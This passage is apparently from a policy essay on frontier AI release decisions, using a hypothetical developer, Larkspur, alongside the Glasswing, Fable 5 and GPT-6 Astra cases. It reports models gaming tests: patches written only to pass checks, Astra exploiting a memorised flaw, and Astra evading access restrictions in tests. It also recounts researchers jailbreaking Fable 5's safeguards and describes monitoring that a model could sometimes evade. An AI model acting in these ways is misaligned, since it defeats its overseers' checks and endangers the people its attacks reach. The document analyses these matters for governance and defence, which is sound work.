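it leaves readers unsure what would move the rating next time. thezvi adds that "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to have strict definitions. Larkspur's 1 in 100,000 may be wrong, but at least a critic can say by how much.

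### Residual risk and marginal risk

Suppose Larkspur's safety case finds that, with every safeguard working, the residual risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the company's tolerance. Suppose also that a rival sells an equally capable model with similar safeguards. If Larkspur kept its model off the market, 90% of the harm would happen anyway, because the attackers would use the rival's. The marginal risk of Larkspur's model is therefore only 1 in 200,000 a year, half the tolerance, so the model passes on marginal risk even though it fails on residual risk.

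The second figure matters because safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. A filter that stops a scientist from getting an answer any attacker can get elsewhere hinders the scientist without making anyone safer. ai.rud.is makes a similar complaint about cybersecurity, arguing that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users while equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, are freely available.

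In its current policy, Anthropic argues more broadly that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It does commit to following its stricter recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

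If the rival also reports only its marginal risk, the two companies' figures understate the total. Each model carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, so together they carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. But each company reports a marginal risk of 1 in 200,000, and these add up to only 1 in 100,000. The two reports leave out nine-tenths of the risk, all of which the companies could remove by acting together.

Small additions also build up. If every new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases multiply that risk by about 2.6, even though no single release looks reckless. Larkspur also wants to sell its model, and the 90% in its calculation is its own guess about what criminals would do without that model. The rival might fix its safeguards next month, which would make Larkspur's model the easy option.

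OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, but sets conditions to limit the damage. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition is the most valuable, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other.

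Marginal risk is a better argument for releasing a well-protected model than for removing its protections. Larkspur might reasonably decide to accept its 1 in 20,000 risk while a similar model is already on sale, but it should then publish both its residual and marginal risk. thezvi praises Anthropic for covering both in its August report. Regulators can add up several companies' residual risks, but not their marginal risks, to estimate the total danger to the public.

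## Releasing a model in stages

A safety case only has to cover a stated use, so a developer with little evidence can start with a narrow one. Larkspur can probably show that forty vetted laboratories won't build a weapon with its model, even if it can't show that the model is safe to offer to everybody. It could release the model to those laboratories first and gather evidence about a wider group in the meantime. This only works if Larkspur can return to the narrower release when the evidence is bad, which gets harder as more people gain access.

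### What a developer can take back

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own agents | Switch the model off and check its work | Damage its agents have done outside the company |
| Selected testers | A few outside experts | End their access | What they have learned |
| Vetted users | Organisations the company has checked | Cut off one organisation or all of them | Attack methods that users have already found |
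| Public interface | Anyone with an account | Add filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | Answers people have saved, including those that rivals use for training |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Stop offering new downloads | Every existing copy |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

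Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code, so the recall probably removed little danger. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

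The off switch worked within hours, but it cut off much more access than the order required. A developer that wants to withdraw a model from only some users has to know beforehand who they are. Larkspur should rehearse cutting off a single customer, a country and a type of request, as well as everyone at once.

If the Amazon researchers had found the same weakness in a model with downloadable weights, its developer could have published a better filter, but anyone who preferred the old behaviour would have kept the old copy. And because elicitation methods keep improving, people might get the model to do more in two years than anyone could in testing. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore have to allow for techniques that don't exist yet.

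Downloadable weights let researchers study a model directly and let users keep their data to themselves. Once users have the weights, nobody can take the model away from them. A hospital that had built its records system around Fable 5, by contrast, would have lost access to the model in June. These are good reasons to release the weights of models that are well below every threshold.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

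OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest in November.

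OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, rather than giving one version to progressively more users. It made the weights of each version downloadable, so it could not reverse any step. It paused between releases to see how people used the smaller versions, and to give itself and outside researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had found that readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest model's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the largest model's output.

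The lack of apparent misuse over nine months may mean that OpenAI overestimated the danger, or that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. The delay also protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University trained their own copy of the largest model with about $50,000 of computing and published it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

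In 2026, Anthropic staged a model's release by limiting who could use it. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. Instead, it set up a programme to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

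The research group Epoch AI later gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. The group judged the model a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. This finding supports the decision to restrict the model.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software |
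| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, which has safeguards; Glasswing members, to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards |
| 21 August | Business customers, to scans of their own code by Mythos 5, but not to the model itself |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply for one of three levels of access |

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Partners were to share as much of what they learned as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The June entrants first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. With Mythos 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days.

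The defenders had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks, or somewhat longer for partners who had started before the announcement. Their access to a version without cyber safeguards has no end date. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the latest generation, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 for everyone else.

### Did the head start help?

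Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

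In November the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

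Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure on its own dashboard, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. It also notes that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

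Maintainers kept issuing fixes between September and November, although VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 in that time. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity checked it for VulnCheck in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), and by Anthropic's count maintainers added another 208 in about two months. More than half of the reports had also entered the ledger since Garrity's check, so many maintainers had had little time to respond.

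Even by the more favorable count, 4,458 reported flaws remain unpatched. At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to patch them all. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

The true backlog is smaller, because some of the reports are wrong or trivial. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had looked into 34 when he posted his results. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. In September's data, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Sorting out these reports takes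 time that volunteer maintainers could have spent on repairs.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project.

The head start seems to have worked well for organisations with paid staff who could repair their own code, and much less well for volunteers. Anthropic's spending was poorly matched to the shortage of people to check and fix problems. It set aside up to $100 million for using the model, but donated only $4 million to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in credits, partly for patching.

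Having models write the patches won't solve this yet. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, and found that few of the patches closed every route of attack without breaking something else. The models often repaired only part of the vulnerable code, or added a check that let the patch pass the tests without fixing the cause.

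A developer planning a head start should therefore decide in advance how quickly it can support repairs, and report flaws no faster than that. It should judge the programme by the share of confirmed serious flaws that users have patched, since the number of flaws found mostly reflects how long the model has run.

### What should open the next stage

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and put Fable 5 on sale.

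Anthropic had evidence for its safeguards. Outside hackers, offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found none. In a separate test, Fable 5 refused every single-message request for help with a cyberattack, even when testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

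But Anthropic had said in its Glasswing announcements that stronger safeguards were needed, and had not said which test results would be good enough. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Fable 5 met a standard set in advance or whether the company looked at the results and then decided they were good enough.

Safety frameworks offer little guidance on when to widen a release. Neither OpenAI's rule for models with High capability nor Anthropic's ASL-3 exception for trusted users specifies what must happen before a model moves from 200 organisations to the public. Larkspur could publish its conditions for that move before the first stage begins.

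| Step | What Larkspur must show first | What would make it go back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to outside testers | It has finished its capability tests, and a daily test message raises a flag on every route to the model | A route on which no flag appears |
| Testers to forty laboratories | It has fixed and retested the weaknesses that testers found, and each laboratory has passed a security check | A laboratory that can't explain its flagged requests |
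| Laboratories to the public | Red-teaming of the public version supports the 99.9% target in its safety case | A universal jailbreak that it can't close within three days |
| Public to downloadable weights | The model stays clearly below the biology threshold after experts have removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it for misuse | Nothing, because it can't go back |

The third step requires evidence that the second stage can't supply. Larkspur chose the forty laboratories because they were unlikely to attack anyone, so three months without misuse would provide almost no evidence about how criminals would use the model. The laboratories' use can show whether the monitoring works and how often the filters block honest research. Larkspur has to get evidence about attackers by paying people to behave like them.

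The developer should also write down who may waive a release condition, and publish any waiver. Otherwise it will tend to release the model on the date the sales team has already promised, whether or not the conditions have been met.

### Who gets in, and for how long

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. A small firm with its own software had no comparable help and might reasonably ask why its largest competitors did.

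Anthropic can argue that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. It estimated that for most of the partners who joined in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A clinic without access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but that doesn't fix flaws in the clinic's own booking system. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and about 200 organisations had them in June.

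The August scans are a better answer. A customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs for its own code but can't ask Mythos 5 for an attack. Anthropic has also widened access for some tasks. According to SecurityWeek, its public model Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but its filters still block requests to write exploits. OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities too. Any company that chooses its users should publish its criteria and answer applications by a set date, or access will go mainly to organisations that already have contacts there.

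A second objection is that these precautions delay attackers by only a few months. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers can use it without filters, and the restrictions on Mythos mostly inconvenience honest people. If ai.rud.is is right about GLM 5.3, an open-weight model has already matched Mythos 5. Something similar happened to GPT-2 in six months.

A short lead can still help defenders, as Mozilla's 271 repairs suggest, but its value depends on what they finish before it ends. A restriction should be easier to lift once it no longer protects anyone, so Larkspur could review each one every three months against the best downloadable model. It should run its own tests, because benchmark scores may miss the ability that prompted the restriction.

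### Models that never leave the company

Some people at the leading companies now doubt that their newest models should be released publicly. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Mills reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

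Keeping a model internal makes sense as a protection against misuse, because criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. The company can still sell finished products, much as Anthropic sells code scans. It would be reckless to release a model for the sake of openness if the company can't make it safe for the public.

The case is much weaker if the danger comes from the model itself. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model used inside the company may also have access to training systems and research code that customers would not get. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

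Keeping models internal also reduces outside scrutiny. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, which they couldn't have done without access to the model. Regulators receive some information about internal risks, but the public learns much less than it would from a release. The company also keeps the benefits to itself. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with an unreleased version of Claude that mathematicians elsewhere couldn't use.

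Outside testers can provide much of that scrutiny without a public release, so a company can hold a model back from sale without hiding it. Larkspur could treat internal use as a stage with its own conditions and a time limit. After three months of wide use by staff, it would have to give outside testers access to the model, with enough time and information to study how staff and agents use it. If Larkspur judged the model too dangerous to share even with them, its own engineers would have to stop using it.

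## Deciding whether to proceed, delay or stop

Once a developer has its test results, safeguards and release conditions, someone has to compare the residual risk with the risk tolerance. The company goes ahead only if the risk is clearly below the tolerance. Otherwise it has to delay or stop, which may cost it hundreds of millions of dollars while its competitors carry on. Executives who wait until then to set the rule for stopping will be under great pressure to make it lenient, so Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote down in advance when they would stop. Both also wrote exceptions, and in 2026 Anthropic completely withdrew its promise to stop.

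### Promises to pause and their exceptions

Anthropic's original commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready always had an exception, though many people took it as a promise without one. Williams and Freund compare two wordings of the exception in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

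The 2023 exception would probably never have applied, but the later exception could apply as soon as one competitor was careless. This made the promise much weaker than it looked.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development only at the Critical thresholds, and only until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had written down the safeguards and controls, even if it hadn't put them in place. OpenAI also promises that safeguards will sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them shouldn't be enough, but it doesn't explicitly make that promise a condition for ending the halt.

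OpenAI's exception for competitors also requires it to share information proving that it is still more protective than the other developer. A competitor's badly protected model is a fairly good reason to relax protections against misuse, because criminals can use that model instead, but it is a poor reason to relax protections against the company's own models. If Larkspur's agents break out and damage a hospital's computers, it doesn't help the hospital that a competitor's agents might have done the same. OpenAI's exception covers all the safeguards in a capability area, without separating the two kinds of protection.

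### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the language that implied a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would bring companies and governments together. When a model crossed one, the company would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade others to do the same. It gives three reasons why this didn't work. First, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't convince others that the risk was high. Second, politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the protections that later models may need, such as security against the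 most capable states.

Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining those protections loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The main argument for the change is about collective action. Suppose Larkspur is one of five similar developers, and each adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade, for a total of ten. If Larkspur pauses alone, its two points disappear, but its customers move to the other four companies, which adds back 1.5. The total falls to 9.5. But Larkspur also stops producing safety research that the others use. If that research was lowering the total by one point, the total rises to 10.5. If all five pause, the total falls close to zero. Each company would therefore like everyone to pause, but would make things slightly worse by pausing alone.

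These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the conclusion. If Larkspur's research is worth only a fifth of a point, pausing alone brings the total down to 9.7. If there is a one in ten chance that its pause leads everyone else to stop too, the expected total falls to about 9.5 even when the research is worth a full point. The argument is strongest for a company whose safety research others use and whose pause nobody would follow, but every company has a reason to overestimate the value of its own research.

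Anthropic had another reason, which didn't depend on competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to add very costly safeguards or even to pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare. Later events offer some support for this. In November 2026, with no pause attached to the AI research threshold under version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on a forecast. If a pause had been compulsory, it might have waited for more data.

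### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The first list includes at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

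It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective protections, if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more vulnerabilities than all the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public.

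Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain why the company decided to go ahead despite the risks it found. If the decision depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. In certain cases, outsiders must also review it.

The approval rule is a useful check, because arguments from marginal risk are the easiest to abuse. But a Risk Report can conclude that the danger is unacceptably high across the industry and still justify continuing. The old policy at least implied that Anthropic would stop in that case, unless it used its exception.

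### GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively. A company that had promised to pause would have faced public criticism, and perhaps regulation, for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Pausing would also have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have spurred others to act. They doubt that a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

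They also think Anthropic let people believe that its promise was firmer than it was, so some readers will now trust its other promises less. Other companies copied Anthropic's original policy and may copy its retreat without adding the Roadmap or the reports. If the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a very capable model.

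They became more positive after studying the policy closely, particularly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports add a lot of value and help to make up for the lost promise. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever actually pause, so the loss worried them less than it worried others. In their view, Anthropic had three options:

1. keep the promise and fall behind when the time came
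2. keep the promise and use the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk it was adding
3. drop the promise, explain why, and publish more

They prefer the third option. They also value the information about models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and note that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard.

Honesty is a strong argument for the change, since a promise nobody expects a company to keep does little good. But the three options leave out a smaller promise. Anthropic could have committed to stop for a fixed time, such as thirty days, whenever it found a model exceeded its risk tolerance. A month's delay wouldn't end its safety research or let its least careful competitor take over the industry, and it would give staff time to repair what they could and governments time to react. But it would do little about a danger that takes years to fix, such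 as theft by a hostile state.

Six months later, OpenAI showed what a short pause looks like.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber ability, as GPT-6 Astra did, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its makers have specially protected against attack.

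| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece; paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
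| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; confirmed that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public |

OpenAI slowed down in three ways, for different reasons. The two-week pause, for which OpenAI gave no exact dates, was a response to the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. OpenAI announced the restrictions on 7 August because of Astra's test results. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the one that went on sale six days later. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

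OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the first finding came the night before the announcement, after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration.

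Some of OpenAI's training and testing for Astra already met the new controls and continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of other tasks were still waiting. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI's competitors didn't follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That was surprisingly confident for a company that had raised its rating for misalignment risk only days earlier. The frontier companies signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped development.

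OpenAI's experience is modest evidence against the fear that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. It paused some training, held back its largest run, and still released its most capable model within weeks. But the delay lasted only weeks, while Anthropic's argument concerned safeguards that might take years.

### What the tests showed

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest effort setting. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different one from memory instead.

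OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The most persuasive evidence came from longer tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety problems but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections and could run commands on the host computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

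Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described in detail covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter label, although it could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell just short of the threshold. That was the right choice, because a 12-hour test can show only the minimum a model can do.

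### The safeguards and who could use the full model

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra carrying out attacks without being told to. For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The older model scored low partly because OpenAI had other models write the requests, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the requests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more convincing. The test also left out the filters that protect the model in normal use. With refusals alone, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have a better than 80% chance of getting through at least once.

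OpenAI also tested the refusals and filters together. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks and found none that were serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them before release.

To test whether Astra would attack on its own initiative, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking tasks and hid an easier prize in the surrounding test system, where taking it would be cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, attacked the surrounding system in 55.4% of tests, while Astra never did. In a milder test, where a model met an access restriction during ordinary office work, Astra tried to get round it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that a test without failures doesn't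 show that a model will stay within limits everywhere.

OpenAI added monitoring of Astra's tool use inside the company and for most outside users. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to slower systems that examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If Larkspur spent $50 million a month running such models, it would pay about $10 million more a month to monitor them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model like Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring, so it can only support the other safeguards.

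When the internal monitoring raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This is an excellent rule because anyone who wants to continue has to produce the evidence.

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. When asked to write a small attack to prove that a flaw is real, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The argument that Astra is safe therefore relies heavily on how well OpenAI checks who joins Daybreak Blue.

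These precautions can hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI also acknowledged that the safeguards would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

### What OpenAI had settled in advance

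| Question | Written in April 2025 | Decided in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is Critical? | Two descriptions of cyber ability | Astra met the threshold, on all the evidence together |
| What has to stop? | Further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only the work that didn't meet the new controls |
| Which safeguards are adequate? | Detailed examples for High, none for Critical | Stronger isolation, encryption, monitoring, and alignment tests before internal use |
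| How little risk may remain? | The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it | The remaining risk was low enough for release |
| Who gets the riskiest abilities? | Vetting users is one possible safeguard | A small test group, then Daybreak Blue |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on advice | The same |

Because OpenAI had already described the threshold, its staff knew what to look for and had a reason to act overnight on a worrying result. A company would be unlikely to restrict work on its best model that quickly if it first had to agree on what counted as dangerous.

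But OpenAI left open the most important decision, which is what would stop a release. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued in 2025 that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it specified no level of assurance for safeguards. Astra supports this criticism, since nobody outside OpenAI can name a test result that would have kept the model off the market on 3 September.

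The order of events also meant that OpenAI never had to stop all development while it worked out what a Critical standard should be. Its duty to halt begins when a model reaches the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and announced stricter controls in the same post. By the time it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient.

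This may be innocent, since the long tests on real software took time to set up and check, and OpenAI restricted much of the work while it waited. But a company would also behave this way if it had the bad incentive that Anthropic described, which is to avoid confirming a dangerous ability until the safeguards are ready. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right. A developer can avoid this doubt by making "cannot rule out" trigger the same halt as a confirmed finding.

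The framework did not require the two-week training pause. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it does not have to pause anything. OpenAI did more than it had promised, and another company with the same framework could have done much less without breaking its commitments.

### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

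OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he chooses, then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

The leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the framework doesn't require board approval to launch a Critical model. Outside testers supplied evidence on particular questions, but the people who made the final judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable were also responsible for the company's revenue.

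*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July, just before the Astra decisions, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff prepare such judgements. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, a company about to make its first decision on a Critical model should be able to name the people who will check the evidence.

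None of this shows the decision was wrong. OpenAI published far more evidence than it had to, including results that made Astra look worse. But it published no figure for the risk it was accepting, so readers have to trust its judgement that the evidence supported a conclusion of "sufficient".

### The new framework that hasn't appeared

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It released Astra without making that update. This didn't break OpenAI's rules, because it had only stated an expectation, but the update would have been the natural place to define a Critical standard.

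The revision that OpenAI promised in August doesn't appear to have been ready by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, covers safeguards at each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release, but it is no substitute for a revised rule on when development must halt.

The delay is understandable, because OpenAI is still learning what works and a rushed rule might be bad. OpenAI could still publish a short interim rule for its next Critical model and replace it later.

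### A stopping rule for Larkspur

Larkspur could write its own rule on one page. If its tests can't rule out that a model has crossed its highest threshold, Larkspur stops training the model and cuts off its internet access within 24 hours. Only safety tests continue. The stop lasts at least 14 days so that nobody can end it quickly to meet a launch date.

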